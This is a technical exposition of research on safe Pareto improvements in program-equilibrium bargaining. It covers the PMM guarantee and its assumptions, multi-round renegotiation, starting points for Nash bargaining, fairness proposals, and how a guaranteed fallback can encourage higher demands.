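### What the theorem assumes

The guarantee (Theorem 3) depends on two assumptions about how programs respond to renegotiation, which DiGiovanni and colleagues list together as Assumption 8.

Assumption 8(i) extends the no-punishment assumption behind Proposition 2 to these new programs. It requires a program that doesn't renegotiate to respond to a renegotiation program exactly as it would respond to that program's default. This applies to every such program that a player uses in a subjective equilibrium or that the other player considers possible.

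Assumption 8(ii) concerns programs that do renegotiate. Player 1 must be certain that extending its program won't make player 2's program less accommodating. In symbols, if RN₁* is player 1's extended renegotiation function, then

RN₂(RN₁*, *a*) = RN₂(RN₁, *a*) ∪ *V*,

where *V* contains only outcomes from the projection that player 1 added, and may be empty. Player 2's set must therefore keep everything it had, and can gain only outcomes that player 1 has just offered. Player 2 must be equally certain about player 1.

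DiGiovanni and colleagues defend Assumption 8(ii) on the grounds that the extension adds no outcome that is better for player 2 and worse for player 1 than the one the players would otherwise have reached. They conclude that player 2 has no incentive to respond in a way that hurts player 1. However, DiGiovanni has since written that Algorithm 2 needs reworking because its unconditional fallback encourages exploitation.

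The theorem starts from a subjective equilibrium in which some player gets less than its PMM payoff. It also requires a transitive selection function and projections that contain at least one outcome. If every player then replaces its program with the PMP-extension, two things follow:

- Every player gets at least its PMM payoff.
- The new programs, with the same beliefs as before, are still a subjective equilibrium.

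### Why extending a program never looks costly

The proof first uses Assumption 8(i) to treat every program as a renegotiation program. A program that doesn't renegotiate behaves just like one whose renegotiation set is always empty. (The paper's formal definition requires a renegotiation function to offer a real improvement for at least one default outcome, so it has to make an exception here.)

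Each program that player 1 thinks player 2 might submit falls into one of three cases when we compare player 1's old program with the extended one. The table illustrates these cases using player 1's program that accepts only outcomes giving player 2 a payoff of at most 0.8. The default outcome is (0,0) throughout.

| Outcomes that player 2 accepts | Old result | What player 1 adds | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
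| (1,1) and (2,0.8) | (2,0.8) | (2,1) to (3,1) | (2,0.8) |
| (2,0.8) and (2.5,1) | (2,0.8) | (2,1) to (3,1) | (2.5,1) |
| (1,1) and (1,3) | No agreement: (0,0) | (1,1) to (3,1) | (1,1) |

In the top row, player 2 accepts nothing that player 1 adds. By Assumption 8(ii), player 2's set still contains everything it did before, so the agreement set and the result stay the same.

In the middle row, the players already had an agreement, and player 2 also accepts one of the added outcomes. Every outcome in the projection is at least as good for both players as the old result. Because the selection function is transitive, the new result must also be at least as good for both.

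In the bottom row, the players previously had no agreement. The new agreement set contains only outcomes from the projection, and each is at least as good for both players as the default.

The extended program therefore does at least as well as the old one against every program that player 1 considers possible, so its expected payoff is at least as high. If the old program was optimal given player 1's beliefs, the extended one is too. The same reasoning applies to player 2. The argument holds even if the players assign incorrect probabilities to each other's programs, because the comparison holds for each program separately.

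### Why two extended programs reach the minimum

We still have to show that the players reach the minimum when both extend. Suppose instead that they end at an outcome *a* that gives a player less than the minimum.

Every outcome that player 1's extension adds gives both players at least the minimum and is at least as good for both as what player 1's old program would have reached. If player 2's program had accepted any of these outcomes, the selection function would have picked a result that gives both players at least the minimum. So player 2's program must have accepted none of them, and player 1's extension made no difference.

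So player 1's old program would also have reached *a* against player 2's extended program. Player 1 must therefore have added its projection of *a*. By the same argument, player 2 added its own projection of *a*. But the two projections cross, so both players accepted the crossing point. This contradicts the conclusion that player 2 accepted nothing player 1 added.

If the players' hard programs didn't previously renegotiate, player 1 adds the outcomes from (1,1) to (3,1), and player 2 adds those from (1,1) to (1,3). The only outcome they both accept is (1,1), so they meet at slot 3. If their old programs would have agreed on (0.8,2), the extended programs reach (1,2) instead.

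This part of the proof needs a stronger assumption than the paper's formal version of Assumption 8(ii). That version covers only programs that the other player considers possible, but in a subjective equilibrium a player may have ruled out the program it actually faces.

For example, suppose each player is wrongly certain that the other will accept its favorite slot. If the other program isn't extended, player 1's real program accepts only (0.8,2) and player 2's accepts only (2,0.8), so they don't agree and both players get 0. If the other program is extended, each program switches to the lottery that favors its own player, so player 1's accepts (2,0.8) and player 2's accepts (0.8,2).

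Now both players extend their programs. Player 1's old program would have agreed with player 2's extended program on (2,0.8), so player 1 adds the outcomes from (2,1) to (3,1). Player 2 likewise adds those from (1,2) to (1,3). The sets still don't overlap, and both players get 0. The guarantee therefore also requires that the programs the players actually submit don't withdraw offers in response to an extension. If the programs meet this condition, the proof works even when the players' beliefs are wrong in other ways.

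### Why a player adds only its projection

A player who benefits from a larger renegotiation set may still have reason to reject some improvements, because accepting outcomes that are better for the other player can leave the first player worse off.

Suppose the defaults lead to (0,0), and player 2 is willing to accept (3,1). Every outcome in player 1's projection gives player 2 exactly 1, so player 2 can't get a better outcome from the projection by refusing (3,1). If player 1 also accepted (2.5,1.5), player 2 could refuse (3,1) and get 1.5 instead of 1, leaving player 1 with 2.5 instead of 3. Even if player 2 didn't change its set, the selection function might pick (2.5,1.5) over (3,1).

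Player 1 could therefore no longer be confident that the larger set would be harmless, and Assumption 8(ii) would be implausible. DiGiovanni describes the general principle as offering only fallbacks that are no better for the other player than conceding completely. A player who follows it doesn't reward the other player for holding out.

Macé and colleagues note that, for the guarantee, each player need only add the outcome in its projection that is worst for itself, which is the crossing point. They include the rest of the projection because a player who accepts (1,1) would presumably also accept (2,1) or (3,1), which are better for it and no worse for the other player.

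A player might instead want to add only its favorite outcome. Player 1 would add (3,1) and leave out (1,1). By an argument like the one above, this is also no worse than adding nothing. But if player 2 added only (1,3), the sets wouldn't overlap, and both players would still get 0.

DiGiovanni and colleagues give two replies. First, a player who wants such a program can still put a PMP-extension inside it as the default. Second, if adding the whole projection gives the same expected payoff as adding only the favorite, they think the player can reasonably be expected to add the whole projection.

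### A preference that may be a tie

The theorem shows only a weak preference for the extended program, which is at least as good as the old one given the player's beliefs but may be no better. The old programs therefore remain a subjective equilibrium too, and the theorem does not show that players must abandon them.

DiGiovanni and colleagues also need a tie-breaking rule, under which players always include more outcomes in their renegotiation sets if their expected payoff stays the same. Macé and colleagues build the same rule into their version of the result. If players choose the extension whenever they are indifferent, each is certain to get at least its PMM payoff.

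The tie-breaking rule matters most when players are overconfident. If player 1 thinks there is a 10% chance that player 2's program would otherwise cause a clash but accepts (1,1), extending its own program raises player 1's expected payoff by 0.1, so the rule isn't needed. But if player 1 is certain that player 2 will give in, it expects 3 with or without the extension. Two players who are both certain of this will clash, and only the tie-breaking rule leads them to prepare for that by extending their programs.

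The rule is reasonable if adding the extension has no downside. But a player who sees no chance of benefiting from it might leave it out if adding it takes even slight effort or carries a tiny risk that the other player would punish it. Assumption 8 rules out that risk by requiring certainty.

Even so, the result gives each player a reason to adopt the method independently. Macé and colleagues contrast the method with a procedure that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and decision theory, proposed in 2013 for bargainers with different ideas of fairness. That procedure also guarantees the PMM if everyone uses it, but Yudkowsky didn't prove that each player would prefer to do so.

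Proposition 4 restates the guarantee as a safe Pareto improvement. Each player's default program is placed inside Algorithm 2, with renegotiation sets that always include the projections. Under the theorem's assumptions, each player then gets at least the larger of its default payoff and its PMM payoff, so nobody is worse off, whatever the defaults were. In the Scheduling Game, players whose defaults lead to (3,1) still get those payoffs, and players whose defaults lead to (0,0) get at least 1 each.

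The players don't have to agree beforehand on a particular improvement, because their projections overlap without coordination. This only partly solves the SPI selection problem, because players may still disagree about improvements beyond the minimum, and Proposition 5 in the same paper shows that they can't always count on getting much more.

The new programs also make the same demands as the defaults inside them. DiGiovanni calls this arrangement participation-independent, meaning that each player demands what it would have demanded if the other hadn't agreed to renegotiate. A player who demanded slot 1 before still demands slot 1, and the projections apply only after that demand fails.

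## Can players secure more than this minimum, and does it help them choose a division?

The PMM can leave a lot unclaimed. In the Costly War game, two nations that reach it avoid a war but get 0 each, without settling how to divide a territory worth 100. They could try to gain more by renegotiating again from wherever the first attempt left them, or by treating the PMM as an agreed starting point for dividing the rest.

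### Renegotiating in rounds

DiGiovanni and colleagues extend their method to several rounds in Algorithm 3. Each program contains a separate renegotiation function for each of *K* rounds. Round 1 works like the single-round method, and each round's outcome becomes the default for the next. If the sets don't overlap in some round, the current outcome carries over. After the last round, the programs play the outcome they have reached.

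No round can undo an earlier gain, because a renegotiation set contains only outcomes that are at least as good for both players as the current one. But players who make a real improvement in every round may still finish only slightly above the PMM, because the improvements can be tiny.

### How four rounds can end at (4,4)

Suppose the nations in the Costly War game use four rounds, and both default programs demand the whole territory and never give way. Without renegotiation, they would fight. Aliceland believes that Bobbesia has submitted one of two programs:

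- **A generous program**, which accepts outcomes that give Aliceland up to 25 in round 1, 50 in round 2, 75 in round 3 and 100 in round 4.
- **A stingy program**, which accepts up to 24, 48, 72 and 96 in the same rounds. In round 4, it also insists on at least 4 for Bobbesia.

Aliceland submits a program that accepts outcomes giving Bobbesia at most 1 unit in round 1, 2 in round 2, 3 in round 3 and 4 in round 4. Bobbesia's beliefs and program mirror Aliceland's. In the table, Aliceland's payoff comes first.

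| Round | What Aliceland expects against the stingy program | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 2 | 48, 2 | 2, 2 |
| 3 | 72, 3 | 3, 3 |
| 4 | 96, 4 | 4, 4 |

To see why Aliceland concedes exactly 4, let *b* be the probability it gives to the generous program. Conceding 4 gets it at least 96 against either program. If it concedes less, it gets at most 100 from the generous program. The stingy program refuses the last improvement, so Aliceland is stuck with the 72 it had after round 3. Its expected payoff is then at most

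100*b* + 72(1 − *b*).

This is less than 96 whenever *b* is below 6/7. At *b* = 1/2, for example, holding back gets at most 86. Conceding more than 4 doesn't help either, since Aliceland never gets more than 96 against the stingy program, and the generous program doesn't require the extra concession.

So both nations concede 4, expecting about 96 in return, and each gets 4. They could have had 50 each.

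The proof works only if the stingy program requires 4, a condition the printed version omits. Otherwise, the program would also accept an outcome that gives Aliceland 96 and Bobbesia 1. Aliceland could then concede 1 instead of 4 without penalty, and the bound of 72 would not hold.

The calculation also assumes that Aliceland makes the same concessions to both programs, although Algorithm 3 lets a player's renegotiation set depend on the other's code. A program that recognized the generous type could concede almost nothing to it and still concede 4 to the stingy one. The example still works if we set *b* to 0, so that Aliceland is certain it faces the stingy program. Aliceland then can't get more than 96, however its program uses the other's code, so conceding 4 is optimal. If Bobbesia is equally certain, they still finish at (4,4).

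### The limit of the guarantee

Proposition 5 generalizes the example. For any number of rounds and any positive margin, there is a subjective equilibrium in which the players improve on the outcome in every round but finish within that margin of the PMM. To finish at (0.04,0.04) instead of (4,4), the nations would concede a hundredth as much in each round. The beliefs in this equilibrium satisfy the assumptions behind the PMM guarantee, so those assumptions can't support a higher guarantee.

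The proposition applies to games that meet three conditions:

- **The players' interests aren't completely opposed.** In a zero-sum game, every outcome is already efficient.
- **The feasible set is continuous and contains the whole Pareto meet.** The players must be able to stop just above the PMM. They can't do this in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the PMM is out of reach.
- **When one player gets its best payoff, every other player gets less than its own best.** If the players shared a favorite outcome, the PMM would already give both of them everything they wanted.

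The example still works with more rounds, but under narrower conditions. With 100 rounds instead of four, a player who fails to agree in the last round falls back only from 96 to about 95. Holding back is therefore less risky, and conceding the full 4 is clearly best only if *b* is below about 0.19. But a player certain of facing the stingy program will concede 4 however many rounds there are.

Macé and colleagues give an informal version with a single round, in which each nation proposes an outcome to replace war, and a replacement takes effect only if both propose it. Aliceland proposes its own favorite because it thinks Bobbesia will almost certainly propose that outcome too. Bobbesia might do so if it expected its own aggressive demands to succeed, and thought that whenever they failed, Aliceland would probably have proposed Aliceland's favorite. Bobbesia would then have to propose the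 same outcome to avoid war.

Proposition 5 shows that some optimistic players end up barely above the PMM, but it doesn't show how often real players would. If each nation were instead certain that the other would accept an even division but nothing worse for itself, each would accept outcomes that give the other up to 50, and they would finish at (50,50). Any guarantee above the PMM therefore needs further assumptions about what the players expect from each other.

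### Could the PMM be a focal point?

Players can form shared expectations around an outcome that stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling called such an outcome a focal point. He asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York City if they couldn't communicate, and many chose Grand Central Station at noon. People expect each other to think of the station, even though it's no better a meeting place than many others.

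Rabin applied the idea to communication before a game. In *Focal Points in Pre-Game Communication*, players negotiate over only a focal set of the game's Nash equilibria. Rabin works out a solution for every possible focal set and examines how such sets can make the outcome more efficient.

A change to the Scheduling Game shows how this could help. Suppose slot 3 paid each player 1.9 instead of 1. Each player's minimum would still be 1, its payoff at the other's favorite slot. If the players considered all three slots, they might hold out for their favorites. If only slot 3 were focal, they would have nothing to disagree about, and each would get 1.9. However, the model takes the focal set as given, so it doesn't predict which outcomes players will find focal.

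The PMM has some qualities of a focal point. Every game with finitely many actions has exactly one, the players can calculate it without comparing their payoffs, and it treats them alike. In the Costly War game, however, (50,50) is also unique and treats the nations alike, and it wastes nothing. Macé and colleagues warn against relying on an even split, because most disputes aren't symmetric and even players in a symmetric one may not expect it. The PMM exists in asymmetric disputes too, but players who noticed it would also notice that they could do better.

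It makes more sense as a common fallback, which players use only if they can't agree on anything better. When each nation must name a single replacement for war, for instance, the names have to match. The PMM is the best replacement that both nations can safely name, so Macé and colleagues find it implausible that a player would expect the other to name something worse. This argument isn't needed for the renegotiation programs in the main theorem, since the sets players add already intersect at the PMM or above it.

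A fallback doesn't determine how the players divide the gains above it. If both nations demand 60 and fall back on the PMM, they get 0 each instead of −50, but their demands are still incompatible. Every division of the territory gives both nations at least 0, so the PMM doesn't rule any of them out.

### The PMM as a starting point for division

Bargaining theorists often choose a division by measuring how much each side gains over the disagreement point, the pair of payoffs the players get if they fail to agree. If the PMM replaced conflict as the disagreement point, the division could change.

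The best-known method is John Nash's bargaining solution of 1950. Roth and Malouf, in *Shared information in bargaining*, state it as a formula. If the disagreement point is (*d*₁, *d*₂), the solution is the feasible outcome (*x*₁, *x*₂) that maximizes

(*x*₁ − *d*₁)(*x*₂ − *d*₂),

among outcomes that give each player at least its disagreement payoff. Nash derived the formula from four requirements:

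- The outcome is efficient.
- Rescaling a player's payoffs doesn't change it.
- Players in symmetric positions get equal payoffs.
- Removing options other than the solution doesn't change it.

In the Costly War game, each unit of territory that one nation gives up is worth one unit to the other. The solution therefore gives each nation its disagreement payoff plus half of the total gain from agreeing. (The exception is when this would give a nation more than the whole territory.)

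Suppose war costs Aliceland 20 and Bobbesia 80. Agreement saves them 100 in war losses and gives them 100 in territory, for a total gain of 200. Splitting this equally gives each side 100 more than war would, so Aliceland ends up with 80 and Bobbesia with 20. If they start from the PMM of (0,0) instead of war, the total gain is 100 and each ends up with 50.

| Payoffs from war | Division starting from war | Division starting from the PMM |
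|---|---|---|
| −50, −50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| −20, −80 | 80, 20 | 50, 50 |
| −20, −200 | 100, 0 | 50, 50 |

Starting from war favors the nation that war would hurt less. In the last row, Bobbesia would lose so much from war that it gives up the whole territory. Starting from the PMM removes this advantage, because the PMM depends only on the efficient outcomes.

For the same reason, Aliceland would object to the change. In the middle row, it would lose 30. Moving the starting point from war to the PMM isn't a Pareto improvement if the nations would otherwise have agreed on 80 and 20. By contrast, using the PMM only as a fallback makes neither nation worse off, provided that their demands stay the same, as Macé and colleagues assume in their sketch. A nation would violate this assumption if it used Nash's formula to recalculate its demand from the new fallback.

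A nation that does well in war also has a stronger claim than the PMM reflects. In the earlier case where Aliceland expects 10 from war and Bobbesia expects −50, renegotiation guarantees them 10 and 0. Nash's solution gives them 55 and 45 from that starting point, compared with 80 and 20 starting from war. Starting from (0,0) would ignore that Aliceland can refuse any deal worth less than 10.

### When giving in is worth something to only one side

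The starting point can matter even when both players get the same payoff from conflict. *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining* (Nalebuff, 2019) gives the example of Abe and Bea dividing a serving of broccoli. Bea wants all of it, but Abe is full after two-thirds. Each values their ideal amount at 1 and smaller amounts in proportion. If they don't agree, both get 0.

Bea's favorite outcome gives Abe nothing. Abe's favorite leaves Bea a third of the serving, which is worth 1/3 to her. The PMM is therefore 1/3 for Bea and 0 for Abe.

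Starting from no deal, Nash's solution gives each of them half the serving, which is worth 1/2 to Bea and 3/4 to Abe. Starting from the PMM, it gives Bea two-thirds of the serving and Abe one-third, worth 2/3 to her and 1/2 to him. Bea does better because she in effect starts with the third that Abe doesn't want, instead of having to bargain for it. This raises her starting point from 0 to 1/3, while Abe's stays at 0.

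Nalebuff reaches the same division of two-thirds and one-third by applying Nash's requirements to what each person sacrifices relative to their ideal, rather than to what each gains over no deal. He doesn't regard this view as more correct than the usual one, since any argument for equal gains can be turned into an argument for equal sacrifices.

Nalebuff had met the problem in practice when his company negotiated with a partner 2,000 times its size over $5 million in savings, and each side chose the reference point that favored it. The partner asked for 80%, arguing that money mattered less to it, so it needed more to gain as much. Nalebuff's side replied that a company that cared so little about money could easily give up 80%.

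Experiments don't settle which view people find natural. Nalebuff reports that when Nydegger and Owen (1974) had people divide tokens that were worth more to one of them, the results were closer to equal sacrifices. But in a 1979 experiment, eight of nine results were at or near equal gains.

Even players who agree on a starting point need a rule for dividing the gains. Nalebuff discusses two alternatives to Nash's solution. One, by Raiffa and by Kalai and Smorodinsky, gives both players the same fraction of their largest possible gain. The other, called relative utilitarianism, puts each player's payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1 and maximizes the total. For the broccoli, the results are:

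| Starting point and rule | Bea's payoff | Abe's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No deal, largest scaled total | 1/3 | 1 |
| No deal, Nash | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| No deal, equal fractions | 3/5 | 3/5 |
| PMM, Nash or equal fractions | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Starting from the PMM makes two of the rules give the same division here, and the third ranks all efficient divisions equally. This happens because the frontier between the two favorites is a straight line. After rescaling, Abe and Bea are in symmetric positions, so the midpoint is the natural choice. If the frontier were bent, the rules could give different divisions again.

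The PMM might also be attractive as a starting point because, when players can share lotteries, Nash's solution from it is always at least as good for both as tossing a coin to decide who gets their favorite outcome. The coin toss gives each player half of its largest possible gain over its minimum. If an outcome gave player 1 less than this, a lottery that put a small probability on player 1's favorite would raise player 1's gain by a larger percentage than it lowered player 2's. This would increase the product of the gains, so the outcome couldn't be Nash's solution.

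Nash's solution from conflict lacks this property. It gives Bea 1/2, but a coin toss would give her 2/3 on average. When war costs the nations 20 and 80, Bobbesia gets 20 instead of the 50 it would average from a coin toss.

Replacing the conflict outcome in Nash's problem is an old idea. In *Independence of irrelevant alternatives, and solutions to Nash's bargaining problem*, Roth (1977) considered a similar reference point, which he called the "point of minimal expectations". According to Macé and colleagues, the pseudonymous writer Diffractor proposed a bargaining solution in 2022 that uses the PMM itself as the disagreement point. They add that Diffractor doesn't address how players would coordinate on it. A player who would do better under another rule, as Abe would, has a reason to insist on that rule.

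Other rules for choosing a starting point favor a very different outcome. Vartiainen (2007), in *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome*, studies bargaining problems with no given disagreement point. He shows that versions of Nash's requirements determine the solution and the reference point together, as the pair that maximizes the product of the gains. Under this method, war would be the reference point in the Costly War game, because gains are largest when measured from the worst outcome. With war costs of 20 and 80, the division would again be 80 and 20.

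### When players disagree about what is fair

Players who can't agree on a rule may still limit how much they lose by disagreeing. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) considers two players who can read each other's code and play four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 12 in total if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. Player 2 offers a deal in which it defects once and player 1 always cooperates, so that player 1 gets 9 and player 2 gets 14.

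Player 1 would gain 1 by accepting. But if it accepts such deals, others who read its code will offer it nothing better. Yudkowsky therefore suggests that a player accept an unfair deal only if the other side also gets less than it would from a fair deal.

Suppose player 1 considers (12,12) fair, while player 2 sincerely considers (11,13) fair. Player 1 shouldn't accept (11,13), because that would reward player 2 for its view. Player 1 could accept (10,11), because player 2 would have got 12 by agreeing with player 1. Likewise, player 2 can accept (10,11) because player 1 gets less than the 11 that player 2 considers fair. Both do better than they would by always defecting.

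In practice, each player would prepare a list of deals, starting with the one it considers fair. Each later deal is less fair to that player and worse for the other. Yudkowsky gives the example of (100,100), (98,99) and (96,98). Players with similar enough ideas of fairness should find a deal that both lists allow.

Stuart Armstrong proposed a simpler rule in reply. Each player names an efficient outcome it considers fair, and each then receives the payoff the other player assigned to it. If player 1 names (12,12) and player 2 names (11,13), player 1 gets 11 and player 2 gets 12, which is better for both than (10,11).

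Armstrong's rule never leaves a player below the PMM if both claims are efficient, because no efficient outcome gives a player less than its minimum. Suppose each nation in the Costly War game claims that its own favorite outcome is fair. Each assigns the other 0, so they end up at the PMM. Both do better with less extreme claims. If Aliceland considers 60 for itself and 40 for Bobbesia fair, while Bobbesia considers 45 for Aliceland and 55 for itself fair, Aliceland gets 45 and Bobbesia gets 40. Together they lose only the 15 by which their claims exceed the territory's value.

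Yudkowsky's version is less definite about the worst case. He suggests players might end their lists early if the deals become too unfair and then fall back on the equilibrium they would play without a deal. A player's guaranteed payoff then depends on where the lists end and on the player's payoff in that equilibrium.

The weakness of Armstrong's rule is that a player's claim doesn't affect its own payoff. In the last example, Aliceland gets 45 whether it assigns Bobbesia 40 or nothing. Commenters on the post objected that this lets a player hurt the other without losing anything itself, which makes threats easy to make. Yudkowsky's lists discourage extreme claims, because a player who makes one also lowers its own payoff, but players who honestly disagree then lose more. Some commenters argued that if both players chose their lists optimally, this penalty would shrink toward zero and the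 result would approach Armstrong's. DiGiovanni and colleagues need their tie-breaking rule for a similar reason.

Neither proposal came with a proof that each player would want to adopt it. A 2017 post, *Cooperative Oracles*, later formalized Yudkowsky's idea by giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited, but it still takes each player's idea of fairness as an input. Yudkowsky openly assumed a "magical" definition of the fair outcome, hoping that knowing how to use one would offer clues about what it should be.

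## Does a guaranteed fallback encourage the other side to demand more?

The programs that guarantee the PMM keep their owners' demands and improve only the outcome when those demands clash. But a player who expects a clash to be less harmful has a reason to write a more demanding default program. DiGiovanni compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. If both players raise their demands because of the fallback, they may clash where they would otherwise have agreed.

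### How the fallback changes the value of a demand

In the Scheduling Game without a fallback, player 1 does better by demanding slot 1 than by giving in only if *q*, the chance that player 2 will give in, is above 1/3. If a clash leads to slot 3 instead of a failed meeting, the expected payoff from demanding rises from 3*q* to

3*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 + 2*q*.

With the fallback in place, player 1 never gets less by demanding than the 1 it gets by giving in. It does better by demanding if there is any chance that player 2 will give in, and loses nothing by trying if there is none, so the risk that restrained its demand is gone.

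The fallback also makes compromise less attractive. Player 1 now prefers demanding slot 1 to a shared coin toss between slots 1 and 2 if *q* is above 1/2, whereas without the fallback *q* would have to be above 2/3.

The change can turn an agreement into a clash. Suppose each nation in the Costly War game is sure that the other would accept an even division, and thinks there is a 90% chance that the other would settle for 40. Each nation's expected payoffs are then:

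| Demand | If failure means war (−50) | If failure means the PMM (0) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 49 | 54 |

Without a fallback, both nations demand 50 and divide the territory evenly. With the fallback, both demand 60. Their demands add up to 120, so each gets 0 instead of 50.

In this example, neither nation gets less than its minimum, so the guarantee holds. But both would have been better off if nobody had offered a fallback. The theorem behind the guarantee allows this because it takes the players' beliefs and default programs as given and shows that players lose nothing by extending those programs. A player who comes to expect the fallback has new beliefs, under which a higher default demand may be best. Extending the programs then improves on the war that two demands for 60 would cause, but not on the even division the nations would have reached without a fallback.

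The fallback does more harm than good if it causes too many extra clashes. Suppose the nations divide the territory evenly whenever they agree. Compared with agreement, each nation's payoff is 100 lower if they go to war and 50 lower if they use the PMM, so the fallback raises their average payoff unless it more than doubles the rate of failure. If war left each nation with −200, its payoff would be 250 lower than under agreement, and the fallback would raise the average unless it increased the rate of failure more than fivefold. The case for a fallback is therefore strongest when conflict is very destructive, even if players respond by demanding more.

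### Fallbacks that are no better than giving in

DiGiovanni's intuition is that a player creates no bad incentive if it offers only fallbacks that are no better for the other side than conceding completely. This is correct when the other side knows what the player will demand. Suppose Bobbesia knows that Aliceland will demand 60 whatever happens. Bobbesia gets 40 by accepting and 0 by refusing and taking the PMM, so it accepts. If the fallback were an even division, Bobbesia would get 50 by refusing, and Aliceland would lose the deal because it had offered that fallback. Even if Aliceland demanded the whole territory, Bobbesia would gain nothing by refusing, since it would get 0 either way.

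But players choose their programs without knowing the other side's program. A player who refuses a demand is betting that the other side will turn out to be more accommodating. The fallback reduces the player's loss if that bet fails, even if it doesn't reward refusal.

Making the fallback slightly worse than giving in doesn't help much. If a clash in the Scheduling Game pays each player *f*, demanding is better than giving in when *q* is above (1 − *f*) / (3 − *f*):

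| Payoff from a clash | Threshold for *q* |
|---|---|
| 0 (no meeting) | 1/3 |
| 0.5 | 1/5 |
| 0.9 | 1/21 |
| 1 (the PMM) | 0 |

Any improvement to the conflict outcome lowers the threshold, so the objection applies to far more than the PMM. The formula also covers players who are unsure whether the other side will accept the fallback. If player 1 thinks that half the programs that refuse to give in would accept slot 3 after a clash, the expected payoff from a clash is 0.5 and the threshold is 1/5.

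### Finnveden's criticism of the published program

A player can also exploit the fallback by accepting fewer improvements after a clash, without changing its default program. Assumption 8(ii) of the theorem is meant to rule out harmful responses of this kind. It requires each player to be certain that if it adds its projection, the other player's renegotiation set will still contain everything it did before.

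Macé and colleagues argue that only a player who punished the other pointlessly would violate the assumption. They reason that player 1's extension gives player 2 nothing to gain by responding badly, whatever set player 2 uses.

In *Update for readers*, a comment on their post, DiGiovanni calls this argument "pretty questionable" and credits the AI researcher Lukas Finnveden with finding the flaw. The published program offers the fallback to any program that uses conditional set-valued renegotiation, no matter how little that program will accept. The argument treats player 2's set as fixed, but player 2 chooses the set, and the fallback affects which set is best.

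A version of the Scheduling Game with shared lotteries illustrates the problem. Both default programs are hard, so the players get (0,0) unless they renegotiate. Before any extension, player 2 thinks that player 1 has one of two renegotiation programs:

- **A firm program**, which accepts only (2,2).
- **A soft program**, which also accepts only (2,2) from most programs, but accepts (1,3) from a program that refuses (2,2) to everyone.

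Player 2 can accept (2,2) and get 2 from either program. Or it can submit a narrower set that contains only (1,3) and (1,1). If *r* is the probability that player 1's program is soft, player 2's expected payoffs are:

| What player 2 accepts | Player 1 doesn't extend | Player 1 extends |
|---|---|---|
| (2,2) | 2 | 2 |
| Only (1,3) and (1,1) | 3*r* | 1 + 2*r* |

The difference comes from the firm program. Without the extension, it shares no outcome with the narrow set, so both players get 0. The extended version also accepts the outcomes from (1,1) to (3,1), so the players agree on (1,1).

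At *r* = 0.6, the narrow set gives player 2 an expected payoff of 1.8 if player 1 doesn't extend and 2.2 if player 1 does. A player 2 who expects the extension will therefore stop accepting (2,2), which raises its expected payoff by 0.2. Player 1 then gets 1 whether its program is firm or soft, when it could have had 2.

The narrow set in this example satisfies the wording of Assumption 8(ii). The assumption excludes programs that accept (2,2) from ordinary programs but refuse it to extended ones, and this program refuses (2,2) to everyone. Once player 2 has submitted it, a firm player 1 still does better by extending, because it gets 1 instead of 0. Player 1's loss occurs earlier, when player 2 chooses the narrow set expecting player 1 to extend. As with the higher default demands, the theorem's comparison can hold even though the prospect of a fallback leaves a player worse off.

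Macé and colleagues originally listed "mild assumptions on players' beliefs" among the requirements for their result. In the July 2026 revision of their post, they call the assumptions "arguably strong".

### Making the offer conditional

DiGiovanni proposes fixing this by making the fallback conditional. Player 1's program would add its projection only if player 2's program didn't punish it for doing so. If player 2's program became less accommodating in response to the projection, it would lose the fallback and therefore the benefit of becoming less accommodating.

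How much this achieves depends on how a program tests for punishment. It could compare how player 2's program responds to player 1's program with and without the projection. This test would detect a program that withdraws (2,2) only from extended programs, but not the program in the example above, whose set is the same in both cases. To detect that one, player 1 would need to know what player 2 would have accepted if it had never expected a fallback, and player 2's code may not contain this information.

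In *Update for readers*, DiGiovanni expressed hope of publishing a corrected version of the paper and described the repair as promising but uncertain. DiGiovanni's April 2026 agenda still lists the repair as unfinished. According to the agenda, a conditional offer appears to be a straightforward solution, but researchers have not yet formally confirmed that it works.

### Participation independence and foreknowledge independence

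Players can refuse the fallback to anyone who demands more because of it. In the Costly War sketch, Macé and colleagues first assume that both nations bargain the same way with or without the fallback. They then make the weaker assumption that Aliceland bargains as it would have without the fallback, and agrees to replace war only if Bobbesia also bargains that way. If Bobbesia raises its demand, incompatible demands still lead to war.

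This protects Aliceland from a Bobbesia that wants both the fallback and a better deal, but not from one that opts out and bargains harder. Macé and colleagues therefore also assume Aliceland expects that Bobbesia, if it changes its bargaining, will act exactly as it would have without Aliceland's offer.

It is harder to say what counts as demanding more because of the fallback. DiGiovanni proposes two definitions, and describes both as provisional:

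- **Participation independence:** a player's demands are the same as they would have been if the other player hadn't taken part in the SPI.
- **Foreknowledge independence:** a player's demands are the same as they would have been if the player had known, before setting them, that the other player wouldn't take part.

In DiGiovanni's example, a player demands 60% of a resource whether or not the other side takes part, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known the other side wouldn't take part. This player satisfies participation independence but violates foreknowledge independence. The nations that think there is a 90% chance the other would settle for 40 behave this way. They demand 60 because they expect a fallback, and once committed, they demand 60 from everyone.

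| Aliceland's demand when Bobbesia | Satisfies neither | Participation independence only | Satisfies both |
|---|---|---|---|
| takes part, as expected | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| unexpectedly stays out | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| stays out, and Aliceland knew it would | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Participation independence gives the other player a simple reason to take part. Suppose Aliceland demands 60 from everyone and Bobbesia demands 50. Bobbesia gets −50 if it stays out and 0 if it takes part, so taking part can't weaken its position. But Bobbesia would have got 50 if Aliceland had never expected a fallback. Participation independence concerns only the choice between taking part and refusing, not any effect that the prospect of an SPI has already had on both options.

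DiGiovanni and colleagues' renegotiation programs satisfy participation independence with any default, including one that demands 60 because the player who chose it counts on the fallback. Their framework therefore satisfies the condition without preventing the increase in demands.

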